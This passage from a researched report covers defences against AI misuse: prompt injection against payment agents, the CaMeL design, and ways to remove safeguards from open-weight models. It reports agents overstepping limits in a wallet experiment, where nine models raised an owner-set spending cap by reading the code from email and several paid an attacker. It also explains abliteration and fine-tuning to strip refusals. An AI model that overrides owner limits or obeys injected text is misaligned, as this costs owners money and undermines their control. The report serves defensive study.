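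The figures are the attacker's chance of finishing, assuming that bans take effect at once and that he can't open new accounts. If the three companies share bans, they stop him as often as one company would if he used only its agents, which isn't often enough if the pieces of the attack look innocent enough. To catch more, the companies would have to combine evidence about activity that none of them finds alarming on its own, such as the three requests in the invoice fraud. That would mean passing on information about large numbers of honest customers, often to a competitor.

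Matching up the accounts would also be hard. The Korean attacker probably reached the DeepSeek model through a reseller, according to The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks*, so DeepSeek might not have known who he was. Technical traces are easier to share than what customers write. The security firm CrowdStrike linked the Korean attacks through an internet address, and the investigators published such traces for other defenders to use.

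Sharing has to be fast, and it has to include the companies an attacker would choose. Straiker sent its findings to the AI developers roughly three weeks after copying CyberCartel's database, and was still trying to reach Moonshot when the story was published. As the table shows, if one of the three providers stays out of the arrangement, the attacker has about six times the chance he would have if all three took part. A sufficiently capable open-weight model on his own computer would help him in the same way. A shared list can also do harm, because a security tester banned by mistake at one company would lose access at every company using the list.

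### Stronger defences at the target

An attacker can divide the work between several companies' AI models, but he has to combine the results when he attacks the bank. The bank can stop him at that point without knowing which models he used, and the same defences also work against attack code that involves no AI. Trend Micro investigated two campaigns in which AI agents attacked Latin American governments and financial firms, in one case by running commands based on Claude's answers. The attackers got into many organisations, but strong security settings could still keep them from getting further, according to a summary by Eventus Security.

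Agents can also make mistakes. In the ransomware case, Claude tried to change the firewall between an Australian energy utility's network and the outside, and the firewall became unreachable. Elsewhere, AI-assisted attackers left behind labels and notes describing what they were doing. Alert defenders could use such mistakes, but shouldn't count on them as models improve.

In PYMNTS's *ING Warns of Massive Acceleration in AI Attacks on Banks* (2026), Daniele Tonella, chief technology officer of the Dutch bank ING, says the bank separates its systems from each other, which makes attacks more expensive. It also shuts systems down at the first sign of trouble, because it considers an intrusion worse than a few hours without service. Tonella accepts that customers may have to wait longer for new features. A few hours' outage would cost much more in an economy where agents make payments around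 the clock, and an attacker who only wanted disruption could cause one by setting off the alarm.

Banks also face a version of the splitting problem. Financial Express' *AI gives hackers ‘machine speed’ attack capability, faster than banks can respond* summarises an Indian report, produced with government agencies, which found that the most damaging attacks often look like ordinary customer sessions and approved payments. The report recommends that financial institutions share information in real time. Banks have an advantage over AI companies here because they can compare a payment with the customer's past behaviour and hold it for a day while someone phones to check. In the invented fraud, the building firm could also check by calling the supplier on a number it already had.

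## Payment agents turned against their owners

An attacker can also use prompt injection to make a firm's AI agent pay him. Some people now give an agent access to their inbox and a wallet so it can pay their bills, and anyone can email that inbox.

### The spending-cap experiment

A spending cap should limit the damage if the agent can't raise it. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agent wallets from the payments company Circle. The wallets hold USDC, a digital token meant to be worth one dollar. The owner sets a cap, and changing it requires a one-time code that Circle emails to the owner. The researchers, from Cornell Tech and Yale, gave each agent a wallet, a web browser and access to the owner's email. Personal assistants often have email access, and here it let the agent read the code.

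The agent had a spending cap of 0.01 USDC a day. It was told to act only on its user's instructions, treat emails as data, and stop and ask if a request conflicted with the user's constraints. Ten models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, GPT, Gemini and Claude families then did each of three tasks 20 times.

| Task | Emails from an attacker | Result in at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| Pay three invoices of 0.01 USDC each | None | 9 of 10 models raised the cap |
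| Pay the same three invoices | One, encouraging the agent to raise the cap | 7 of 10 raised the cap |
| Summarise the inbox | Three, posing as the owner and demanding 0.02 USDC | 5 of 10 raised the cap and paid the attacker |

No attacker caused the nine failures, although the headline of PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) suggests otherwise. The agents had a bill to pay, and the cap prevented them from paying it. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 requested a higher limit, found the code in the inbox and raised the daily cap from 0.01 to 5 USDC. It then paid the invoices and told the user what it had done. It called the cap a "default policy" in its message, so it may not have recognised the cap as the owner's choice. The task also described the agent as running without human supervision, which may have discouraged it from asking.

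The count of nine includes every model that raised the cap at least once in 20 runs, whether it did so once or every time. Only Claude Opus 5.5 never raised it. It paid up to the limit and reported the remaining invoices. With no failures in 20 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

In the second task, the attacker's email claimed that the finance team was away until Monday and warned of late fees. Some models identified it as a probable injection and became more careful. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 raised the cap less often with the email than without it. An attacker might therefore do better with a plain fake invoice that contains nothing resembling an injection.

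In the third task, most models summarised the false request and asked whether to go ahead. The attacker couldn't see the question but could predict it, so he sent two more emails, 15 seconds apart, saying yes. The Qwen and DeepSeek models often paid. Gemini 2.5 Flash paid once, while the newer Gemini model and the GPT and Claude models largely resisted. All ten models received the same set of emails, so an attacker who tailored his emails to a particular model would probably do better.

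### Why an email can give orders

The software around a language model combines the developer's rules, the user's request and any material the agent has fetched into one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, but the model has only learned to follow them, and nothing forces it to treat an email as information rather than as an order. In a well-written payroll program, by contrast, the text in a name field can never run as a command.

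An attacker who gets the agent to read an instruction he wrote doesn't need a password, because the agent already has permission to do what he wants.

The Dutch digital bank bunq had an assistant with this weakness. Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* how their security company, Blue41, attacked it in a controlled test. Blue41 sent a customer €0.02 and wrote instructions in the payment's description. When the customer asked to see recent transactions, the assistant fetched the description and displayed a phishing message that looked like a request from the bank to log in again.

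Such a message is more convincing than a phishing email because it appears inside the bank's own app and can mention real transactions. The attack could work without the assistant moving any money, since a customer who believed the message would give the attacker what he needed. Bunq already had filters, but the description looked like ordinary transaction data when the filters checked it alone. Vissers and Van hamme report that bunq has since fixed the flaw and that they checked the fix.

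Criminals have also put such instructions on live websites. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports two campaigns found by the security company Zscaler. One site posed as the documentation for a programming library. Hidden text told coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and explained how to send the money to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to treat it as the real site.

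Zscaler tested the sites on its own agent, using 26 different models. Four of them made the fraudulent payment. Two others accepted the fake DeBank site as genuine, but only when they didn't have the real site for comparison. These tests show that the method can work, but not how many agents outside the laboratory have paid.

### Training and detectors

Developers can train a model to give less authority to text that comes from a tool than to its user's request. They can also put a detector in front of the model to remove suspicious text, or mark the untrusted parts more clearly. All of these defences rely on a model to recognise an attack, so they offer no hard guarantee, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) points out.

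Training has nevertheless helped a lot. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo, a standard test with 97 ordinary tasks in office work, Slack, banking and travel, and ran 949 attacks against each of five models with no outside protection. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. They succeeded 1.5% of the time against the newer Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5.

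Newer models are not always safer, however. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), GPT-6 Astra passed all 26 adversarial tasks, while GPT-6 Luna passed only two. A firm that switched its payment agent to another model in the same family could lose most of its protection without noticing.

A defence that stops a fixed set of attacks may still fail against an attacker who adapts to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that stronger, adaptive attacks got past defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5's perfect score as proof of immunity, because large-scale adaptive attacks have broken every frontier model they were tested on.

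Limits outside the model can still work after an attack has fooled it. In *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026), two Claude models operated a cryptocurrency wallet in 20 sessions, some of which contained injections. Both models ignored a fake invoice, but both proposed a deposit to a fake bridge (a service that moves tokens between blockchains) because the documentation they were reading recommended it. A list of approved recipients blocked the deposit. In a scripted version of the same attack, two systems that used a language model to judge the transaction let it through. The test was small, and the agents knew they were on a research network, which may have made them more careful.

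A list of allowed recipients limits where money can go, but it doesn't ensure that a payment is due. *APort Vault* (2026) tested 14 models in a simulated bank by replaying attacks that people had written for a public hacking contest. At one level, 809 of 1,293 prompts led every model to request a payment, and each payment went to a recipient the rules allowed.

### Approval that the agent can't give itself

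Having a person approve each payment seems safer, but if an agent makes 500 payments a day and each check takes 30 seconds, the checks take more than four hours a day. Tallam and Miller (2025) warn in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that people who get too many such requests approve them without reading. They suggest letting harmless actions through after a basic check and saving the strictest approval for irreversible ones. That helps an office assistant more than a payment agent, because most of a payment agent's actions are hard to reverse.

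The approval also has to come from the owner. Breckenridge and colleagues prove that no approval method is secure if every message between the owner and the wallet company passes through a computer that the agent controls. If that computer has handled every secret the owner has, the agent can simulate an owner who says yes and send the company the same messages a real approval would produce. Any method that accepts the real approval must also accept the simulated one.

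The owner therefore needs a separate trusted device that can either show the owner something the agent can't read or receive something from the owner that the agent can't forge. The link between the device and the company must meet the same condition. A security key with a button but no screen fails, because the agent can display one payment on the laptop while the key signs another. Codes sent by text message or email also fail.

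The researchers built a phone app, Countersign, that meets both conditions. It shows the owner the exact action and asks for a fingerprint or face scan. It then signs the approval with a key that can't leave the phone's secure hardware, and the company checks evidence from Google or Apple that the app and key are genuine. The app still relies on the phone's operating system, and on an iPhone the company can't verify whether anyone has tampered with that system. The app also can't make the owner read the action before approving it.

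Circle chose a simpler remedy. After the researchers reported their results in September, it warned users in its documentation not to give an agent unrestricted access to the inbox that receives the codes. Following that advice would have stopped the agents in the experiment. But people give agents email access because it is useful, and an agent might still reach the inbox through a browser where the owner is logged in.

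### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

Google DeepMind designed CaMeL (2025) on the assumption that text from an attacker may fool the model that reads it. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), a planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program that says which tools to use and in what order. The planning model never sees untrusted material such as emails or web pages. A second model, the reader, extracts facts from that material but has no tools.

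Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program. It tags every value with its sources and the people allowed to see it, and keeps track of the tags when the program combines values. Each tool has a policy, a short piece of code that someone has written for it. Before each use of the tool, the policy checks the tags and allows or refuses the action.

Willison proposed the split between the two models in 2023. The split prevents an email from adding steps to the plan, but an attacker can still change the values that the existing steps use. CaMeL added the tags and policies to deal with this.

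### An honest and a poisoned invoice

Suppose a building firm tells its agent to pay today's invoice from Northgate Timber, an invented supplier. The planning model writes four steps:

1. Find today's email from Northgate Timber.
2. Have the reader extract the invoice number and the amount.
3. Look up Northgate's account in the firm's own supplier list.
4. Pay that amount to that account.

An attacker posing as Northgate sends an invoice for €9,500, when a genuine one would be for €1,840. It contains hidden instructions for any AI to pay into a new bank account and email the firm's customer list to an outside address. An ordinary agent might do both, because the hidden instructions are part of the same text sequence as the firm's request.

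In CaMeL, the planning model finished the program before anything opened the invoice. The program has no step for sending the customer list, so the agent can't send it even if the hidden text fools the model that reads the invoice. The attacker also can't redirect the payment to his own bank account, because step 3 takes the account from the supplier list. He can still change the amount, which the interpreter has tagged as coming from an email.

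What happens next depends on the policy. Nikolaou and colleagues give an example of a strict rule, under which the tool that sends money may not receive a recipient or an amount from an untrusted source. This rule stops the poisoned invoice, but it also stops the honest one, whose amount comes from an email too. The firm could write a looser rule that accepts an amount from an invoice if it doesn't exceed the matching purchase order in the firm's own records. If the firm ordered €1,840 of timber, the results are as follows:

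| | Honest invoice | Poisoned invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Amount the reader returns | €1,840 | €9,500 |
| Account the plan uses | Northgate's, from the supplier list | Northgate's, from the supplier list |
| Strict rule | Refuses | Refuses |
| Purchase-order rule | Pays | Refuses |

If the attacker asks for only €1,840, the looser rule lets the payment through, but the money goes to Northgate and the attacker gets nothing. The firm may still have the nuisance of paying again when the real invoice arrives and then asking for one payment back.

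A new supplier is more difficult because its account isn't on the list, so the plan would have to take the account from the invoice. Without a rule about recipients, the money would go to the attacker even though the plan ran exactly as written. The rule makes the agent stop, and somebody at the firm then has to check the supplier and add it by hand.

### What the protection costs

Reported results for CaMeL on AgentDojo vary widely, and the tests behind them differ. Tallam and Miller put its completion rate under strict policies at 67%. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL on the full set of tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) ran only the banking tasks, three times each. Nikolaou and colleagues used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and ran no attacks.

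| Test | Harmless tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* | 29 of 97 (30%) | 0 of 629 |
| Garby and colleagues, policies on | 18 of 48 (38%) | None in the runs that finished |
| Nikolaou and colleagues | 49 of 97 (51%) | Not tested |

Protection clearly stops agents from completing many legitimate tasks, though these figures don't give a single estimate of the loss because the models and adaptations differ. In the *SecureClaw* comparison, agents using either of two other defences completed 59 of the 97 harmless tasks. One defence let through 24 of the 629 attacks and the other let through four. Garby and colleagues found that switching on CaMeL's policies halved the number of tasks it completed, because they ruled out many legitimate jobs.

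Separating planning from reading also makes tasks harder to complete. An ordinary agent can adjust after seeing a tool's output, but CaMeL's planning model has to write code for that output without seeing it, so it needs to know the exact format in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the effect with no policies switched on, using AssetOpsBench, a test of multi-step professional tasks. Completion fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so better planners may make the design more practical. CaMeL also uses two models instead of one, which Tallam and Miller say roughly doubles the number of model calls.

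The best reason for a firm to accept these losses, even though GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, is that criminals can send far more than 949. Peters-Gill and colleagues calculate that the true success rate could be as high as 0.4%. At that rate, a million poisoned invoices would lead to 4,000 payments, and a new kind of attack could succeed much more often. CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on whether the model recognises the attack. But a firm will switch CaMeL off if it blocks too much honest work.

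### Where CaMeL stops helping

CaMeL needs a plan before it reads anything, which suits paying an invoice better than an open-ended job such as sorting an inbox. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer through screenshots. The planning model writes the whole program at the start, with branches for what the agent might find. A malicious page can't add a branch, but it may influence which one the agent takes. If the plan is to pay urgent invoices at once and hold the others for review, an attacker can mark his invoice as urgent to avoid review.

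A planning model can also write a program so flexible that the separation disappears. In one AgentDojo task, the agent must read a file and follow its instructions precisely. Garby and colleagues describe how, with policies off, CaMeL's planning model wrote a loop that matched each instruction in the file to a tool. The loop did what the user wanted, but it also let anyone who could change the file control the agent.

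The protection can also fail between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues linked three agents, each with its own CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants that contained an attacker's instruction, one coordinated the work and one sent messages. The coordinator included a summary containing the instruction in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planning model treated the request as trusted, and the agent emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers fixed this by adding a separate channel for untrusted data, after which no attack succeeded on their version of AgentDojo. Agents bargaining for different firms would also have to trust each other's tags.

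Tallam and Miller expect writing the policies and keeping them consistent to be difficult in companies with hundreds of tools. CaMeL also checks each action separately, just before the agent takes it. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore built an extension that checks the entire plan before it runs, so that a firm can require, for example, that approval always comes before a certain step. The extension can't check facts known only while the plan runs, such as who can currently read a shared file.

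CaMeL controls what the agent does with its tools, but Tallam and Miller point out that it doesn't inspect what the agent tells its user. CaMeL might not have stopped the attack on bunq. The plan would have been to fetch the transactions, have the reader summarise them and show the user the summary. A fooled reader could have put the phishing message in that summary.

False information is harder to defend against because it needn't contain any instruction. Garby and colleagues built an agent with a tracking system whose rules they had proved correct by computer, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the agent did exactly that, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with his own payment request. The attack failed when the researchers stopped the agent from marking the file as trusted,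 but then the agent couldn't pay honest bills from files either. CaMeL's developers regard this case as outside what their design should prevent.

Much fraud against payment agents may be this simpler kind. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, 112 of 141 recorded scam events were repeat charges or charges above the listed price. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests to pay again for data it had already bought, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. Ordinary software could catch these cases by comparing each charge with earlier receipts and the price list. A fake invoice for something the firm has never bought is harder to catch, because there may be no record to compare it with.

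### Who bears the loss

At present, owners usually bear the loss, according to the personal finance publication Kiplinger. It compares using an agent to lending someone a credit card. If that person buys the wrong thing, the bank still treats the purchase as authorised by the customer. American Express is the only card provider it names that covers mistaken purchases by AI. Kiplinger's account relies on one executive, Aaron Painter of the identity-verification company Nametag, who expects legislation to protect customers eventually.

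The comparison works less well when the agent has broken a limit. In the Circle experiment, the owner had authorised the agent but set a cap, which the agent raised. The wallet company's records would still show that the company sent a code to the right inbox and got the correct code back. Nobody could tell from those records alone whether the owner had approved the change.

Who pays for losses also affects which designs companies adopt. If owners bear every loss, developers and wallet companies have little reason to choose a safer design that completes fewer tasks. If banks bear the losses, they may keep agents out. Breckenridge and colleagues report that some banks already block agents or limit them to reading accounts, because the banks can't tell an authorised agent from a rogue one.

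A signed approval from an app such as Countersign would make it easier to settle a dispute. The company could claim that the owner approved a payment only if it had a valid signature for that exact payment, and the owner could not then claim that the agent had acted alone. The signature would not settle who should pay if a convincing fake invoice had deceived the owner as well.

Until the rules are clearer, Painter advises owners to give an agent its own account with a limited balance. The agent can then lose only what the account holds, as long as it can't top up the account from the owner's savings.

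## Open-weight models whose safeguards anyone can remove

Filters, monitoring and identity checks work only if someone other than the attacker controls the computers that run the AI. With an open-weight model, the attacker can download the weights, run the model on computers he owns or rents, and decide which safeguards to keep.

### Why the usual safeguards fail

A developer can publish a filter along with the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such tools trivial to disable, since the user can run the model without them. The developer can't monitor use because it never receives the queries, and it has no account to ban. Redwood Research concedes that its plan for catching would-be bioterrorists doesn't help at all with open models.

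Refusals take slightly more work to remove because training has built them into the weights, but removing them is still cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a team that used fine-tuning to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large open model from Meta, for under $200 of computing.

Another method, abliteration, needs no training. The user runs the model on requests it refuses and on requests it answers, then compares the activations. The average difference between the two groups gives a direction, r, that goes with refusing. If r has length 1 and h stands for the activations at some point in the model, the user replaces h with

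h′ = h − (r · h) r

This removes the part of h that lies along r and leaves the rest, so the model mostly stops refusing but keeps most of its abilities. Many people skip this step and download a model that someone else has altered. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) cites an audit that found over 8,600 open models with modified safety training. People had downloaded them tens of millions of times, and more than half came in a format suited to home computers.

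A developer can't undo the release of an open-weight model. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its closed model GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. As Casper and colleagues point out, OpenAI could not have done the same with its open model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading over 3 million times a month. Even if a website deletes the model, everyone who has already downloaded it keeps their copy. The developer therefore has to judge the risk before release, including the risk from whatever other people may later learn to do with the weights.

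### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers of open models have usually reported how often the released version refuses harmful requests. This rate is a poor measure of risk when anyone can remove the refusals. Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI therefore fine-tuned the larger of its two models to be as dangerous as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test. OpenAI assumed the attacker was a skilled team that had millions of dollars to spend on computing and could improve such a model but not build one from scratch.

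They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and its scores on general science questions did not suffer. To improve its biology skills, they trained it to search the web, answer specialist questions, and find errors that another model had inserted into laboratory protocols. To improve its hacking skills, they gave it a computer terminal and 264 puzzles from security competitions, and blocked the websites that published the solutions.

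They compared the results with those of OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking). OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1. The extra training barely improved its hacking. It scored below o3 throughout, and neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The altered gpt-oss mostly failed because of ordinary mistakes, such as managing its time badly or abandoning promising approaches.

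OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the altered model did not reach High in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. OpenAI judged that the release would add little risk and went ahead.

The comparison with other open models was cautious, because OpenAI didn't fine-tune those models for harm too, which would have made gpt-oss stand out even less. The finding that gpt-oss fell short of the High threshold is less certain, because Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and didn't try retraining the model on the dangerous texts that OpenAI had filtered out. Someone with better methods could still make the same weights more dangerous years later.

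Comparing each release with existing open models can also miss risk that builds up over many developers' releases. If each new model scores 3 points higher than the best existing one on a test of dangerous skills, each developer may consider that a small step, but after ten releases the best open model scores 30 points higher. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and advise developers to consider the absolute level of risk too. Their test is still better evidence than a refusal rate, and Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported a similar test before release.

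### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If fine-tuning can always remove a model's refusals, a developer might do better to build a model that lacks dangerous knowledge. OpenAI tried a mild version of this with gpt-oss by filtering some hazardous texts out of the training data and roughly halving several biology datasets. This made no clear difference, since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not halved.

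O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, removed far more training data in *Deep Ignorance*. They had an AI model list key terms from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to biological weapons. Software then searched every document in the training data and flagged those that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the total. For one model, the researchers discarded all the flagged documents, including much harmless biology. For another, they had a small classifier review the flagged documents from the last phase of training and put back the ones it judged harmless. The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

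The researchers trained the models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (individual weights), and tested them on questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but not itself dangerous. A model could score 46% on the original multiple-choice test by always picking the longest of the four answers. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a harder format in which the model never sees the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format.

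The filtering caused no measurable loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension. But these models were weak for their size, so the result may not hold for a leading model.

The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had failed within several hundred steps.

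*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) calculates that one such attack needs about ten hours on a single rented chip, or $50. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 training steps can run thousands more. They place more hope in the difficulty of getting suitable text, because the biology dataset they used came from a project that cost over $200,000. But if one attacker assembles such a dataset and shares it, or shares the retrained model, other attackers don't have to assemble their own. AI that can do most research work would also make the texts cheaper to find and sort.

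An attacker can also put the missing facts in the prompt without changing the weights. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the abstract that contained the answer. They expect the model to add little in such cases, because a person who has found the right paper could read it without the model's help. This is more reassuring for a chatbot than for an agent that can search thousands of papers and plan experiments from them. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own field better than novices do, so a model without the background knowledge might also search badly. They knew of no test of this in large models.

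The team found that circuit breaking, a form of training that scrambles the activations dangerous text normally produces, was a partial remedy. Models trained this way failed to use the abstracts. But an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstracts could defeat every defence the team tried.

Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can work against hacking, which is closely tied to the skills defenders need.

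### Training models to resist tampering

Other researchers have tried to make refusals themselves hard to remove. In a method called TAR, developers simulate an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjust the model so that it stays safe afterwards. In simplified form, they look for weights θ that make this sum as small as possible:

L_useful(θ) + λ · L_harm(A(θ))

Here A(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack. L_useful is large when the model does ordinary tasks badly, L_harm is large when the attacked model gives harmful help, and λ sets the balance between the two. The weakness is A, because developers can simulate only the attacks they think of, and a real attacker can use a different learning rate, dataset or method.

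Casper and colleagues report that developers of defences against fine-tuning often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but that when other researchers attack these defences, the best hold for only several hundred fine-tuning steps. O'Brien and colleagues left one such defence, TAR, out of their comparison, partly because earlier tests had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent.

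*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models against nine kinds of tampering. Five were versions of one Llama model with special defences, including TAR. For each model and attack, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. They rated how fully the altered models answered harmful requests, from 0 to 1. Every model, defended or not, reached at least 0.74 under its worst attack. The study tested whether models still refuse, not whether they lack knowledge, so it doesn't count against filtering.

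### Durable ignorance in 2026

Newer work therefore focuses on the main phase of training, when a model acquires most of its knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents, which keeps more of the surrounding harmless text. For their largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters, an attacker needed 13 times as much fine-tuning text to undo the removal as to undo a leading method applied after training.

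Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and trained models to be bad at a subject. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and began by removing the most medical fifth of the training text. An ordinary training step adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next word better. After every 50 of these, Glarou and Jaggi took one step the other way on some of the removed medical documents, making the model's predictions worse. They then measured how much medical text an attacker would need to bring each model up to the level of an unfiltered one:

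| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million tokens | 0.47 million tokens | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million tokens | 1.58 million tokens | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million tokens | 2.09 million tokens | 20 |

The ratio grows with model size, which is encouraging because the models of most concern are far larger. But 2 million tokens is still very little text, and the attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models used almost 150 times as much. Suppression also stopped outperforming word-level filtering on medical exam questions when Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack for longer.

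Filtering may matter most for specialised biology models, which developers usually release openly. Maiwald and colleagues, several from the UK AI Security Institute, trained protein models on data that excluded viral proteins. This made the largest model clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but no worse with other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the ability for at most about $80. Larger models cost more to fine-tune, but the cost would have to be far higher to stop even a small laboratory. Restricting access to viral sequences would also hinder biologists, who need public databases of them for their work.

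A developer also can't rely on a test showing that a finished model lacks knowledge of a subject as evidence that it resists tampering. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that two models can reveal equally little about a subject but learn it at very different speeds. The speed depends on how each model's predictions change as an attacker adjusts its weights, and questioning the unmodified model doesn't measure that. The developer has to attack the model to measure it, and the result applies only to the attacks tried.

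### The case for releasing weights

Open models also help the people who defend against misuse. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that defenders can adapt such models and run them on their own systems to look for flaws or respond to an attack. A hospital can do this without sending patient records to an AI company. A skilled tester whom Anthropic's verification programme turns away can still use an open model. A firm with its own copy of the weights is also safe from a sudden suspension like that of Fable 5.

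Open weights also let new companies compete without paying for training from scratch and communities adapt models to languages that large developers neglect. Outside researchers can check a developer's claims, as Hossain and colleagues did. If AI does most of the work in an economy, it may matter even more that no single company or government can switch it off or dictate how people use it.

Tse and colleagues come from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open models and so has an interest in the argument. They still want developers to apply stricter danger limits to open models than to closed ones, because nobody can add safeguards later. Although open weights remove one single point of failure, they can also create another. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that if many products depend on a few open models, one flaw can spread through all of them,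 and nobody can make every user install a fix.

In 2024, a US government review found too little evidence to justify restricting open-weight models, but advised the government to prepare to monitor them and act if their abilities grew. Redwood Research suggests that developers should not openly release a model that makes biological weapons much easier to build until society has strong defences against them, or until other steps in making a weapon are hard enough to stop people anyway. Most models could still be released openly under this rule, but someone would have to decide when the defences are good enough.

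Developers can also release a model in stages, giving access to a small group first and watching for trouble. Casper and colleagues discuss splitting a model so that part of it runs on the user's computer and the rest stays on the developer's server. The developer could still cut off anyone who misuses the model, but constant communication between the two parts slows it down, and an attacker might reconstruct the missing part.

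### How long restrictions on closed models last

Open models lag behind closed ones. Casper and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 and 2025 that put the lag at 6 to 12 months. More recent papers are less exact. Hossain and colleagues write of several months, and Maiwald and colleagues of a few. The lag also varies by skill. The altered gpt-oss had roughly caught up with o3 in SecureBio's biology tests but still trailed it in hacking.

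Restricting closed models, whether by a filter, a ban or trusted access, can keep an ability from attackers for only about as long as this delay. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. If the older estimate held for its hacking skills, a comparable model would become available for anyone to download between October 2026 and April 2027, even if Anthropic filtered its own models perfectly.

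If someone fixes a software flaw in those months, an attacker who later gets a capable open model can't exploit it. But in Project Glasswing, fixes lagged far behind discoveries. Biological threats are even harder to defend against, because the human body can't be patched like software, and better vaccines, air filtration and disease surveillance take years to build.

Attackers with little money may have to wait longer. Tse and colleagues observe that the largest open models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, which for now limits the danger mainly to well-resourced groups. Governments could lengthen the delay for everyone by persuading developers to keep the most dangerous models closed, but a single developer's refusal would defeat this effort. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the safety of open models an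 area of mutual interest between countries because the models spread across borders.

### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a closed model's weights can remove its safeguards, as anyone could if the weights had been released openly. He also doesn't have to wait for open models to catch up, because he already has the newest model. If the developer doesn't notice the theft, it may go on believing that its restrictions work.

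RAND, an American research institute, has defined five levels of security for model weights, based on the attackers each should withstand. The first is meant for amateurs, the second for professional hackers looking for easy targets, and the third for criminal gangs and disloyal employees. The fourth should stop routine operations by states with strong hacking abilities, and the fifth should stop those states even when they make the theft a top priority.

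Bowman expects the weights of an AI that can do any remote job to be among the most sought-after resources in history. He nevertheless plans to protect them against all but the most sophisticated state attacks when such AI first arrives, which is roughly RAND's fourth security level. He leaves protection against the strongest attackers until models are broadly superhuman.

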